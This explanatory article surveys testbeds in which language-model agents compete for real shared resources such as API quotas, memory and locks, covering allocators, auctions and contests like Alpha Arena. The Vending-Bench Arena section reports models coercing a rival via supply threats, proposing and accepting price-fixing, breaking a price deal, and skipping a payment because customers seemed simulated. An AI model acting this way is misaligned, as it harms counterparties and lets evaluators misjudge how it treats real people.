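# Testbeds in which language-model agents compete for real shared resources

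## Described payoffs and real contention

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that runs in a loop: it reads a situation, calls a software tool, reads the result and acts again. An ordinary program called the scaffold executes the tool calls, passes the results back to the model and may retry calls that fail. Agents that work at the same time often need the same resources, such as processor time, memory, a file that only one program may edit at once, or an online service that limits requests. Contention occurs when one agent's use of a resource reduces or delays what others can get.

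Most experiments on how language-model agents share a scarce resource describe the resource in text, including how much there is, what each agent may take and the payoff of each choice. A testbed for real contention gives the agents a real resource that can run out and records how they use it.

In a hypothetical case, ten agents each have 12 requests to send in the next minute to a shared service that can handle only 60 in that time. In the text version, a prompt tells each agent the limit, that nine other agents use the service, and that if it is overloaded, everyone's requests succeed in the same proportion. Each agent replies with the number of requests it would send. If all ten reply "12", the experimenter divides 60 by 120 and tells each agent that six of its requests went through, although no requests were actually sent.

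In the working version, ten agents have jobs to finish and call a service that actually handles only 60 requests a minute. The prompt need not mention the limit or the other agents. If five agents send all their requests in the first few seconds, they use up the minute's capacity, and the other five get error messages. What happens next depends on details that don't arise in the text version. The model may mistake the error for a fault in its own code. The scaffold may resend the request three times before the model sees anything. An agent may discover that it can combine its 12 requests into one.

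The text version is better for observing a choice, because the experimenter knows what every agent knew and what the best possible outcome was, and can repeat the game a thousand times with one word changed. But an agent's answer to a question about a limit is poor evidence of how it will behave when it hits one without warning. The version with a real shared resource produces a log of when each request arrived, which agents waited or tried again, and which jobs got done. That log is harder to interpret, because an agent that got little may have held back for the others' sake or may just have been slow.

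Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has names for much of this. In a congestion game, each player picks from several resources, and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many players picked it. The usual example is drivers choosing between two roads, and ten agents choosing between two servers fit fairly well. The service above fits less well because an agent's result there also depends on how early it arrives. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, is hard to keep anyone out of, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. An account shared by ten agents is a common-pool resource, but it would stop being one if each agent had a separate quota.

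In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone. Suppose ten agents could finish 60 jobs a minute by taking turns. Instead, each immediately resends every refused request, and the service spends so much effort on refusals that only 40 jobs get done. If an agent that held back alone would just lose its place, no agent has a reason to stop. The price of anarchy measures the loss as the best achievable total welfare divided by total welfare in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 60/40, or 1.5, provided no equilibrium is worse.

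### Four levels of realism

Between a paragraph of text and a commercial service under load there are intermediate arrangements, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Level | What the agents deal with | The 60-request service at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Described game | Text states the resource, the choices and the payoffs; nothing runs out | The prompt gives the limit, and each agent names a number |
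| Coded simulator | A program computes the state of an imaginary resource from the agents' choices and reports it back | Agents call what looks like a service; a program tallies the calls and returns "accepted" or "refused" |
| Emulated resource | Working software or hardware whose capacity, delay or loss the experimenter sets | A server does actual work for the agents, behind a limiter that the experimenter has set to 60 |
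| Live resource | A resource in ordinary service, whose capacity and outside load the experimenter does not fully control | A commercial provider allows the account 60 requests a minute, and other customers' traffic sometimes slows it down |

Experimenters lose some control with each step down the table. They can repeat the same environment exactly in a simulator, but not on a live service. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) used a simulator to run every condition on the same 12 environment seeds, numbers that fix a program's chance events, and collected fresh model responses each time. Agents who knew that nine clients were active therefore faced the same environment as agents who did not know, so the experimenters could attribute a difference in behaviour to that information.

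### A test for real contention

The most important distinction in the table is between the coded simulator and the emulated resource. The test is whether one agent's use would still reduce another's if nobody computed or narrated a payoff.

Contention is real if agents still affect one another when the scoring is removed. The described game fails this test because, without the experimenter's arithmetic, only ten numbers remain and none affects any other. The coded simulator looks more realistic but also fails, because its agents share only a tally. An emulated resource passes, since an agent whose request the server refused still lacks the answer it needed to finish its job, even with all the scoring code deleted.

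A rate limiter and a simulator can both count calls and return "refused", but the limiter controls access to a server that does something for the agent, whereas the simulator's tally doesn't control access to anything. Neither the agent's view of its tools nor a realistic interface is therefore enough to establish whether contention is real.

*Worse Together* (2026) describes an environment in which between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to complete a queue of jobs overnight. All the jobs draw on one budget of API tokens, the units in which model providers meter use, and the budget is smaller than the total demand. The agents use a tool named labctl to submit jobs, scale or kill running ones, and cancel those still waiting. The budget is an emulated resource if submitted jobs actually run and use tokens that other agents then go without. If labctl only lowers a number in a table,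 the same environment is a coded simulator, and an agent may be unable to tell which it is in.

The test concerns only physical scarcity. People often confuse scarcity with two other properties that make an experiment feel real: consequences outside the experiment, such as someone losing money or a customer going without lunch, and opposed goals, where one agent does well only if another does badly. Ten agents working for the same owner on the same project can still starve each other of processor time, even though their goals are not opposed. Two chess programs have perfectly opposed goals but need not share anything scarce. Two well-known competitions between models also show that these properties can occur separately.

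### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the American AI lab Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design. Four of the models were American (Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1). They traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, usually with leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. Each model's only goal was to maximise its own profit. Every two to three minutes the scaffold sent each model the same instructions, fresh market data and the state of its own account, but no news or record of its earlier decisions. The model chose to buy, sell, hold or close, and the scaffold placed the order.

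The models' payoffs came from trades on an exchange rather than from a calculation by Nof1. The exchange matched their orders with real counterparties and charged real fees, so the resource was live. In principle the models also competed for it, because when one buyer takes the cheapest contracts on offer, the next buyer pays a little more.

Nof1 reproduces one trade in full, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20-fold leverage, a position worth about $67,000. The prompt for that trade listed open interest, the quantity of contracts outstanding, as about 25,459. If that figure counts bitcoins, as the scale of the market suggests, Claude's position was roughly 1/41,000 of the total. If all six models had put their entire stakes into bitcoin at the same leverage, they would together have held $1.2 million in a market of about $2.7 billion. Open interest is an imperfect guide to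 how much an order moves the price, because that depends on how many offers are near the current price when the order arrives. A large order at a quiet moment can still move the price slightly. Even so, if any one model had been absent, the other five would very probably have finished about where they did.

Their goals were also separate. Every gain on a perpetual future is another trader's loss, but in a market of this size that trader was almost certainly an outsider, so all six models could have made money. Only two did. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3-Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek, with the other four between $5,799 and $4,126. A later overview, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), agrees on the two winners but gives different losses for the rest. It reports a 31% loss for Claude, for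 instance, where ForkLog's balance implies 42%. The models traded real money, but the season provides little evidence about how agents treat each other because each model was in effect trading alone.

Nof1 came closer to a contest in Season 1.5, which began on 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks in four parallel modes, with $10,000 per model in each. According to ForkLog, models in the Situational Awareness mode could follow the others' results and their own current rank. Grok 4.20 gained 34.59% in that mode on 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 trades in one run under the same prompt. Sina cautions that the experiment cannot show whether Grok's restraint was a response to its rivals or an effect of market conditions. The leaderboard made the models rivals, but they were still not competing for a shared resource, because a model that rose in rank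 took nothing out of the other accounts.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, built a competition that is nearly the reverse. It is based on Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to manage stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The Arena version puts several agents at the same location and lets them email each other. Anthropic reproduced the instructions in its April 2026 system card (a report on safety and capabilities) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Each agent's instructions are to "maximize your profits relative to theirs", with a warning that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after a year.

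Goals could hardly be more opposed than that. One agent's gain in relative profit is by definition a loss for the rest.

The customers, however, are simulated. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the original single-agent benchmark, uses GPT-4o to set each item's normal sales, reference price and price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Once a day, the program scales normal sales according to the gap between the agent's price and the reference price. It then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, adds random noise, and caps sales at the stock in the machine. Vending-Bench 2 keeps this simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option.

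The Arena therefore fails the test, because its buyers exist only in the program. When one agent cuts the price of a Coke, its neighbour loses sales because the program assigns the buyers elsewhere. Removing an agent from the Arena would change the others' results a great deal. Removing a model from Alpha Arena, which does have a live resource, would hardly change the others' results. A study of real contention has to get right both how much the agents affect one another and where that effect comes from.

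The Arena is still informative about strategy. In a round against Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, an earlier version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supply, then threatened to cut off that supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, but it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In a later round, covered in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

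Andon Labs notes that five runs is a small sample. The findings may also depend on how the simulated customers choose. If nearly every customer buys the cheapest drink, undercutting ruins the other sellers, so an agreement not to undercut is worth a lot. Customers programmed to stay loyal or not to compare prices would change the reward for collusion, and might well change how often models collude. The findings therefore describe these models under this demand rule, and more runs would not show whether they hold under others.

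What happens in the Arena affects no one outside it, and the models often realize this. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said at the AI Engineer conference (2026) that an evaluator therefore cannot tell whether the test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or how it behaves when it believes that nobody can suffer.

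Andon Labs has responded by giving agents real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a cafe in Stockholm. In an earlier project, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. People bought real goods there, but no other agent competed for the shelf space. Real customers make an agent's mistakes more consequential, but they do not make agents compete with each other. Ten agents sharing a limit of 60 requests a minute do compete for a real resource, even if the experimenter later discards all their work.

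## The shared resource and the rule that divides it

An experimenter who wants agents to compete has to choose a scarce resource and a rule for dividing it. These choices determine what an agent loses when demand exceeds capacity and what it can do to lose less. An agent can resend a refused API request a second later, but it may lose ten minutes of work if the operating system kills its process.

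### What happens at the limit

| Resource | What happens at the limit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| API quota | The service rejects further requests | Whoever asks next, however little it has used |
| Processor time | Running programs slow down | Every agent that is computing at that moment |
| Memory | The operating system kills a process | The owner of that process, which may not have caused the shortage |
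| Bandwidth | Packets of data queue up, and the network drops those that don't fit | Everyone on the link, especially senders that slow down in response |
| Exclusive lock | Other agents wait | Everyone except the holder |
| Compute budget | Work stops until someone adds money or the next period starts | Agents that still have work to do |

Model providers usually set API quotas for a whole organization. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* states that individual users do not each get their own limit. Once the organization reaches a limit, further requests fail with error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests.

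Several limits can apply at once, and the one that agents reach first may not be the obvious one. The smallest of the three standard sets of limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows an organization 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2 but only 500,000 input tokens, or 125 tokens per request. Agents typically resend a long history at every step, so they could run out of input tokens long before requests. But tokens that the service reads from its cache don't count toward the input limit. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. An agent can therefore leave more of the limit for the others by keeping the opening of its prompt unchanged, so that the service can read it from the cache.

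Anthropic also applies a "ramp limit" to how fast an organization's use of a model can grow. The limit equals the highest use per minute in the recent past plus a fixed step, up to the ordinary rate limit. One agent's successful requests can therefore raise the limit for all agents in the organization, but a sudden burst from one agent can also cause the others' requests to be refused. A prompt that described this service as a fixed pool of requests would misstate the rules of the game.

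A spending cap returns the same error code as a rate limit, but the shortage can last for weeks instead of seconds. When an organization on Anthropic's Start tier has spent $500 in a month, its requests get error 429 until the next month begins. Retrying doesn't help, and the response omits the usual header stating how long to wait. An agent that reads only the error code can't tell which kind of shortage it faces. Holding back requests in a quiet minute helps no one under a rate limit, because most of the unused capacity is lost. Under a spending cap, unspent money stays in the budget, though another agent may spend it.

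Memory limits are less predictable than either. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers (isolated environments with their own files and processes), relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to kill a container that exceeds its memory limit. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the kernel does this only when it detects that memory is short. An agent can therefore exceed its limit without penalty while other agents use little memory, but have its process killed for the same behaviour when they use more.

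On a crowded network link, well-behaved senders slow down when packets go missing, which leaves more room for any program that ignores the losses. A coding agent that holds a lock, such as one on a file that another agent also wants to edit, has no reason to hurry. If it holds the lock for 20 seconds while its model chooses an edit, and nine other agents need the lock, they lose a total of 180 seconds of working time and the holder loses none. Two agents that each hold a lock the other needs will wait forever unless something intervenes.

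### Which resource runs out first

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AgentCgroup* that memory limits how many coding agents can share a machine. They ran Claude Code on 144 tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Each task ran in its own container, with no resource limit, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. On average, an agent used only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Its memory use stayed near 185 MB until it ran a tool such as a test suite or a package installer, then typically jumped to between 500 MB and 2 GB and fell back within a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times that task's average.

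Zheng and colleagues allowed 2 to 4 GB per agent, so 128 GB holds 32 to 64 agents. With that many agents, the processor would be less than 36% busy.

This calculation compares peak memory with average processor use. If both are averages, the processor runs out first instead. Even the most extreme task averaged 264 MB, so the machine's memory would hold more than 450 such agents, while about 180 agents running Haiku would keep all 24 cores busy. If both are peaks, the processor also runs out first. Some agents briefly used more than 1.75 cores, so 14 of them peaking together would overload the processor, while it would take 32 agents to fill the memory.

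The mixed comparison still makes sense for someone running the machine, who can plan processor time around the average but has to plan memory around the peak. Agents that together need too much processor time slow down for a few seconds, but if they need too much memory, they lose a process and, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the context that the model has built up. A rerun may not recover that context. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

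Zheng and colleagues estimated their limit from agents running one at a time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, ran many agents together on a machine with 24 virtual cores and 216 GB of memory. They replayed recorded model responses but executed the tool calls for real, and raised the arrival rate from 0.5 to 6 jobs a second. Agents that answered questions by searching a local collection of texts saturated the processor at one job a second. On HotpotQA, one of the two question-answering benchmarks, the average job took 13.1 times as long at the highest rate as at the lowest. Agents fixing bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark saturated the processor at two jobs a second.

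The limits were different for other jobs. Even at the lowest arrival rate, agents working on BigCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, wrote about 200 MB a second to a disk that could handle at most 207. Web-search agents spent most of their time waiting for outside services and slowed down by at most half, although their memory use grew by nearly 100 GB. Agents working on APPS, a set of algorithm problems, never saturated the processor and did not noticeably slow down.

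An agent's resource use depends on its scaffold as well as its task. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten scaffolds on the same 11 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 52.95% of the variance in peak memory, and the task explained only 4.22%. One scaffold, MetaGPT, launched 117.2 programs per tool call, while another, CAMEL, launched 3.0. If agents with different scaffolds compete for memory, the results may mostly reflect differences between the scaffolds.

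Memory may never become scarce if each container uses little of it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes containers that use about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at peak. Running 512 of them at once uses 5% of a server's 2 TB of memory.

An agent that is waiting for its model uses almost no processor time but keeps its memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that retained memory built up rapidly across idle agents when 20 ran together. Where memory is scarce, a slow model therefore leaves less for other agents, because its agent holds memory for longer. Where processor time is scarce, a slow model can instead reduce competition. When Choi and colleagues made the model's responses three times slower for SWE-bench agents on two cores, the containers hit their processor limit in 41% of scheduling periods instead of 78%, because fewer tools ran at the same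 time. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) likewise found that faster graphics processors for the model can shift the bottleneck to the ordinary processor that runs the tools. Two models that made the same decisions at different speeds would thus put different pressure on a shared machine, and a researcher who didn't account for speed could mistake this for a difference in cooperation.

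### The token bucket

Once a resource is scarce, something has to decide who gets it. This mechanism, the allocator, may be a rate limiter, a scheduler, a lock or an auction. Anthropic's API uses a rate limiter known as a token bucket. Its tokens are permits to send requests and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model processes. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The limiter adds tokens to a bucket at a steady rate and discards any that arrive when the bucket is full.
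2. When a request arrives, the limiter checks whether the bucket holds enough tokens for it.
3. If it does, the limiter removes those tokens and lets the request through.
4. If it doesn't, the limiter leaves the bucket unchanged and rejects the request. Some versions put the request in a queue instead.

If the bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens a second, and each request uses one token, then at most B + rt requests can get through in t seconds. B determines how large a burst the service accepts, and r determines the long-run average rate.

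In a hypothetical example, the bucket starts full with 10 tokens and refills at 1 token per second. Ten agents send 3 requests each at the same moment, and their scaffolds retry every rejected request after 5 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Tokens in the bucket | Requests sent | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
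| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 80 | 30 | 50 |

After 20 seconds all 30 requests have succeeded, but the agents have sent 80, including 50 retries. No other schedule would have finished sooner, since the limit allows only 10 + 1 × 20 = 30 requests in that time.

Now suppose that one agent, which got nothing through in the first round, retries every second while the others still retry every five seconds. It takes the tokens that arrive in the first three seconds and finishes, whereas it would otherwise have waited until at least second 5 and perhaps until second 20. At second 5, the others find two tokens instead of five. If all ten agents retry every second, the last request still succeeds at second 20, but they send 240 requests instead of 80.

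How much harm this race does depends on how the limiter treats rejected requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward its per-minute limits and warns that constant resending can prolong the problem. As an extreme example, suppose the bucket above also lost a token for every rejection and could drop below zero. It would stand at −20 after the first round. Five seconds later it would be back up to −15, and the 20 retries would take it down to −35. As long as the agents kept to their schedule, the service would never accept another request. The prompt wording "ten requests at once, then one a second" would fit this limiter and the original equally well.

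Agents that obey rate limits can also cause problems. Anthropic's rate-limit errors normally include the number of seconds to wait, and if ten agents receive the same number and wait exactly that long, they all retry at once. For errors that don't include a wait time, OpenAI recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay so that clients don't retry at the same time.

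### What each rule rewards

A token bucket limits total use but does not divide it among agents. It accepts requests first come, first served, as long as tokens are available. This favors agents that run a fast model, retry aggressively or request resources before they need them. An agent that first considers whether it needs a resource may lose it to another agent.

Equal shares remove the race because the allocator gives each agent the same portion. It redistributes whatever some agents leave unused. This rule rewards an agent for launching sub-agents if the allocator counts them separately. If one of ten agents launches four sub-agents, it controls 5 of 14 shares, and its portion rises from 10% to 36%. Agents already launch sub-agents for ordinary reasons. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, sub-agents accounted for 17.3% of the time that Haiku's tools ran. A testbed with equal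 shares therefore has to specify whether a share belongs to a process, an agent or an owner.

Under proportional shares, each agent's portion depends on a weight, and the source of that weight determines which behaviour is rewarded. If agents state their own needs, they gain by exaggerating. In the control system that Zheng and colleagues propose, an agent may declare before a tool call that it needs a lot of memory or a little, and the system uses this to set the limit for that call. This could work well among agents with one owner, but an agent competing with agents that have other owners would have little reason to declare a small need.

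Proportional division can lead to overuse even when agents cannot inflate their weights. PlanetLab, a worldwide network of computers that researchers shared, divided its machines proportionally. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues call the result a "tragedy of the commons" in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*. Each new job on a busy machine shrinks every other job's share, and if use is free, the new job's owner is not charged for the harm.

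Auctions address this by making each user give something up. Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, recast processor scheduling as an auction, and MacKie-Mason and Varian (1992), in *Some Economics of the Internet*, outlined a market that would price network congestion. The main argument for auctions is that they give the allocator more information. Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) argue in *Mirage* that first-come service and fair sharing give users no way to express how important a request is. An auction rewards an agent for knowing what its job is worth, knowing what its rivals will offer, and finding any loophole in the auction.

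### Quotas that remove the contention

Fixed quotas are the simplest way to stop agents from starving each other, but they can also remove the competition the testbed was meant to study. If ten agents use a service that allows 60 requests a minute and each gets exactly 6, the service is no longer a common-pool resource, and the experiment shows only how each agent copes with its own limit.

Strict quotas also waste capacity. Suppose one agent has 24 requests to send and the other nine have 4 each. Together they have 60, which the service could handle in one minute. With a quota of 6 requests per agent per minute, only 42 get through in the first minute, and the busy agent needs four minutes to finish.

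Loosening the caps gradually restores contention. With a cap of 12 per agent, five busy agents can use up the whole supply, and with a cap of 60 a single agent can. Anthropic lets customers set such caps on workspaces, the subdivisions of an account. In its example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, so the other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and whatever the capped one doesn't use. The organization's limit still applies if the caps add up to more than that limit, and only then can workspaces that all stay within their caps leave too little for each other. An experimenter can adjust contention by changing the sum of the caps relative to the total supply, without changing the tasks, prompts or tools.

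A quota on one resource may leave another shared. Separate limits on processor time and memory would not have isolated the BigCodeBench agents from one another, because they all wrote to the same disk.

Companies that host agents have good reason to let them compete for resources. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reserving a fixed allocation for each agent's whole lifetime with a system that lends idle capacity to other agents and delays a tool call until the machine has room for it. The sharing system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work on the same hardware. Contention among agents is therefore likely to be common, and an experiment that allows it is realistic.

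### Spawn

Researchers built markets for real computers long before language-model agents existed. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a system designed at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center that auctioned idle time on office workstations. Each idle machine took sealed bids for its next slice of time, often 60 seconds long. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if no one else wanted the slice. In a single auction of this kind, a bidder does best to bid what the time is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

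The winner had the machine to itself. If its program was still running when the slice ended, it could buy more time at the going price before anyone else. If it couldn't pay, the system killed the program, which could neither restart nor move to another machine. The bidders were parts of large simulations. Each simulation received a steady income in the system's own currency and could spread over as many machines as it could afford.

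The market worked much as its designers hoped. On six workstations with $0.06 a second entering the economy, the price on each machine should in theory have been $0.01 a second, and the average was $0.0098. When a newcomer doubled the total funding, the price doubled within a few rounds. A high-priority task with 70% of the funding received about 60% of the computing time. In a simulated network of 64 machines, three tasks with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

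Prices in a single auction were much less steady. Waldspurger and colleagues examined one with three bidders that received $1, $2 and $3 a round and saved their money whenever they lost. The price averaged $6, the bidders' combined income per round, but swung repeatedly between $3 and $8. The bidders' shares of machine time came close to the 1:2:3 ratio of their incomes only over long periods. The researchers therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing each machine's time directly in proportion to funding, which would give the same average result without the price swings or the overhead of bidding.

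Their suggestion makes sense for the bidders they had. In the fairness experiments, each program offered all its money for the earliest available slot and never tried to outguess a rival, so the auction was a roundabout way to calculate proportional shares. Spawn also had no defence against users who forged currency or cheated. It therefore provides evidence about how an auction behaves on real machines, but very little about how self-interested bidders behave in one.

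### Mirage

Chun and colleagues built Mirage to share out a testbed of 148 small wireless sensors hung from the ceiling of Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley. The users were researchers with deadlines, and from December 2004 they could get time on the sensors only by bidding in a virtual currency. A bid might offer up to 99 units for four consecutive hours, within the next day, on any 64 sensors that measured temperature and humidity. Every hour the system chose the winning bids, and the winners paid what they had offered.

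To reward patience, the system took the currency that winners paid and redistributed it among all accounts, so a project that stayed away at busy times built up credit for later. A tax on savings kept idle projects from hoarding credit. In the first four months, the auction allocated 312,148 sensor-hours to 11 projects. Users' bids for an hour on one sensor varied by more than four orders of magnitude, and prices rose exponentially before conference deadlines, differences that equal shares would have ignored.

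Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005), in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator*, recorded how users tried to exploit the system. At first everyone could see the outstanding bids, and some users offered only 1 or 2 units when they saw no competition. These low bids would do little harm if users who valued the time more raised their bids when a rival appeared. But people found rebidding a nuisance and revised a bid at most once, so the auction could close on offers that understated what the time was worth to them. Software agents might well behave differently, since a scaffold can revise a bid hundreds of times.

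A more damaging strategy exploited the booking calendar. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and before one deadline all of it was taken. After that, one new hour went on sale every hour. A 16-hour request could be met after 16 hours, while a 32-hour request had to wait twice as long, so the shorter request won no matter how much the longer one bid. Users asked for less and less time, until winning bids were down to two hours, too short for some experiments. In March 2005 the operators hid the bids and extended the calendar to 104 hours, but still required every booking to start within 72, so short and long requests became eligible at the same time.

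Users soon found a weakness in the new version. Mirage ranked bids by their value per sensor-hour and accepted them in that order, as long as they fit. One project had offered 1,590 units for all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. A competitor wanted the same 97 sensors for four hours and split its request into three bids. It offered 130 units for 40 of them, or about 0.81 per sensor-hour, which put that bid at the top. With 40 sensors gone, no request for all 97 could fit, and past results suggested that everyone else was asking for all 97. The competitor got the other 57 for 6 units. In total it paid 136 units, or about 0.35 per sensor-hour, less than the 0.51 offered by the project it displaced.

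Ng and colleagues began work on a replacement that would evaluate combinations of bids instead of ranking bids one by one. They could not use the only known design that both made honest bidding optimal and found the best allocation of bundles, because it required far too much computation, and faster approximations did not guarantee that honest bidding was optimal. An experimenter who auctions bundles of processor time, memory and bandwidth to language-model agents faces the same trade-off, and has to check whether a winning agent valued the resources most or had worked out how the auction picks its winners.

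## Goals, actions, timing and feedback

An allocator can only divide what the agents ask for. How much they ask for, and when, depends on their goals, the model, the scaffold and the age of the information they act on. A record of who got what reflects all of these, so an experimenter who wants to learn about the models has to plan how to separate their effect from that of the other factors.

### One agent's first minute

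In a hypothetical testbed, ten agents share a search service that handles 60 requests a minute. One agent needs three searches to write a short market report.

| Time (seconds) | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model receives its task and a list of tools | Experimenter |
| 6 | The model asks for all three searches at once | Model |
| 6 | The scaffold sends three requests; the service accepts one and refuses two | Scaffold, then allocator |
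| 8 | The scaffold resends the two; the service refuses both | Scaffold, then allocator |
| 12 | The scaffold resends them again; the service accepts one | Scaffold, then allocator |
| 12 | The scaffold gives the model two sets of results and the message "temporary error" | Scaffold |
| 21 | After nine seconds of reasoning, the model starts writing with the results it has | Model |
| 50 | The model asks for the third search again, and the service accepts it | Model, then allocator |

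The service received eight requests from this agent, but the model issued only four searches, and the other four requests were automatic retries. A researcher who had only the service's log might conclude that the agent kept sending requests to a busy service, while one who had only the model's transcript would see it turn to other work after an error.

The scaffold also determined what information the model received. The service had refused the requests because too many agents were using it, but the scaffold reported a "temporary error". Nothing in the model's input suggested that other agents existed, so the model could hardly take their needs into account.

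If agents compete for the API that runs the model itself, the model has even less control. When the API refuses a request, the model doesn't run, so it can't decide how to respond to the refusal. Until a request gets through, only the scaffold can wait, retry or switch to another model, and the testbed measures the scaffold's retry rule.

To separate the two, the experimenter needs four records that share one clock:

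- the full text that the model received, with the times at which it began and finished its reply
- everything the model wrote, including any visible reasoning and the exact tool calls
- every request that the scaffold sent, with the tool call it came from, the attempt number and the rule that set the wait
- the allocator's answer to each request and the capacity left at that moment

With these records, anyone can check whether a request was the first attempt at something the model asked for or a retry that the scaffold added. The library that the scaffold uses to reach a service may add its own retries, so the third record has to come from the point where requests leave the machine.

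Good logs record who issued each request, but not what would have happened with a different model. To test the model's effect, the experimenter can replace it with a script that makes the same tool calls regardless of the results. Any congestion that remains comes from the tasks and the scaffold. Another check is to turn off automatic retries, so that the model has to handle every refused request itself.

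### Giving agents competing interests

The least artificial way to create competing interests is to give each agent its own job and a deadline. The prompt contains nothing about competition, so an agent that floods the service does so without being told to. The reason is hard to determine, because the agent may be indifferent to the others or unaware of them. To test this, experimenters can tell half the groups that nine other agents depend on the service. If the informed agents send just as many requests as the uninformed ones, ignorance is not the explanation. However, deadlines put more pressure on slow models. In one minute, a model that takes two seconds per step can take 30 steps, while one that takes ten seconds can take six.

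When each agent has its own budget, spending credit on one job leaves less for its others, so its spending shows how it ranks them. But unlike the researchers who bid on Mirage, a language-model agent has no use for leftover credit unless the experimenter creates one. An agent that finishes with half its budget unspent may have been considerate or may have planned badly.

When agents are scored by rank, as in Vending-Bench Arena, harming a rival helps an agent as much as doing better itself. Suppose an agent can finish six jobs while its only rival finishes five. If it hogs a lock, it finishes five and the rival finishes three. An agent that wants to finish as many jobs as possible should not hog the lock, but an agent scored on its lead should, since its lead would grow from one job to two. Sabotage under rank scoring therefore shows that a model can find such a move and is willing to make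 it when the scoring rewards it, but it is weak evidence that the model would do so on an ordinary task.

Explicitly telling agents to be selfish mostly tests obedience, but it provides a reference point for their default behavior. If agents send 22 requests a minute when told to be selfish, 8 when told to share and 20 when told neither, their default is close to selfish. If they sent 9 when told neither, their default would be close to sharing. The selfish condition alone could not distinguish these cases, because agents would send 22 requests a minute in both.

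A testbed also needs a comparison group of agents that share a goal. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that programs built to serve a single overall goal can still fail to sustain cooperation when each has only limited information. If congestion occurs among agents with separate goals, an experimenter can't attribute it to those goals without checking whether it disappears when the agents share one.

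### What taking turns hides

In many experiments with several language-model agents, the agents take turns. This makes the results easy to follow but removes much of the difficulty of sharing a working system.

Taking turns prevents race conditions, faults in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose two coding agents read version 7 of a file at about the same moment. The first saves its edit as version 8 after 20 seconds. The second, still working from version 7, saves after 30 seconds and overwrites the first agent's edit. If they had taken turns, the second agent would have read version 8, and both edits would have survived.

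In turn-based play, the environment doesn't change while a model thinks. In a running system, an agent may see that a server is idle, reason for 15 seconds, and find a queue when it tries to use it. Its reasoning may have been sound for the situation it saw. Longer reasoning can make this problem worse because the observation becomes more out of date.

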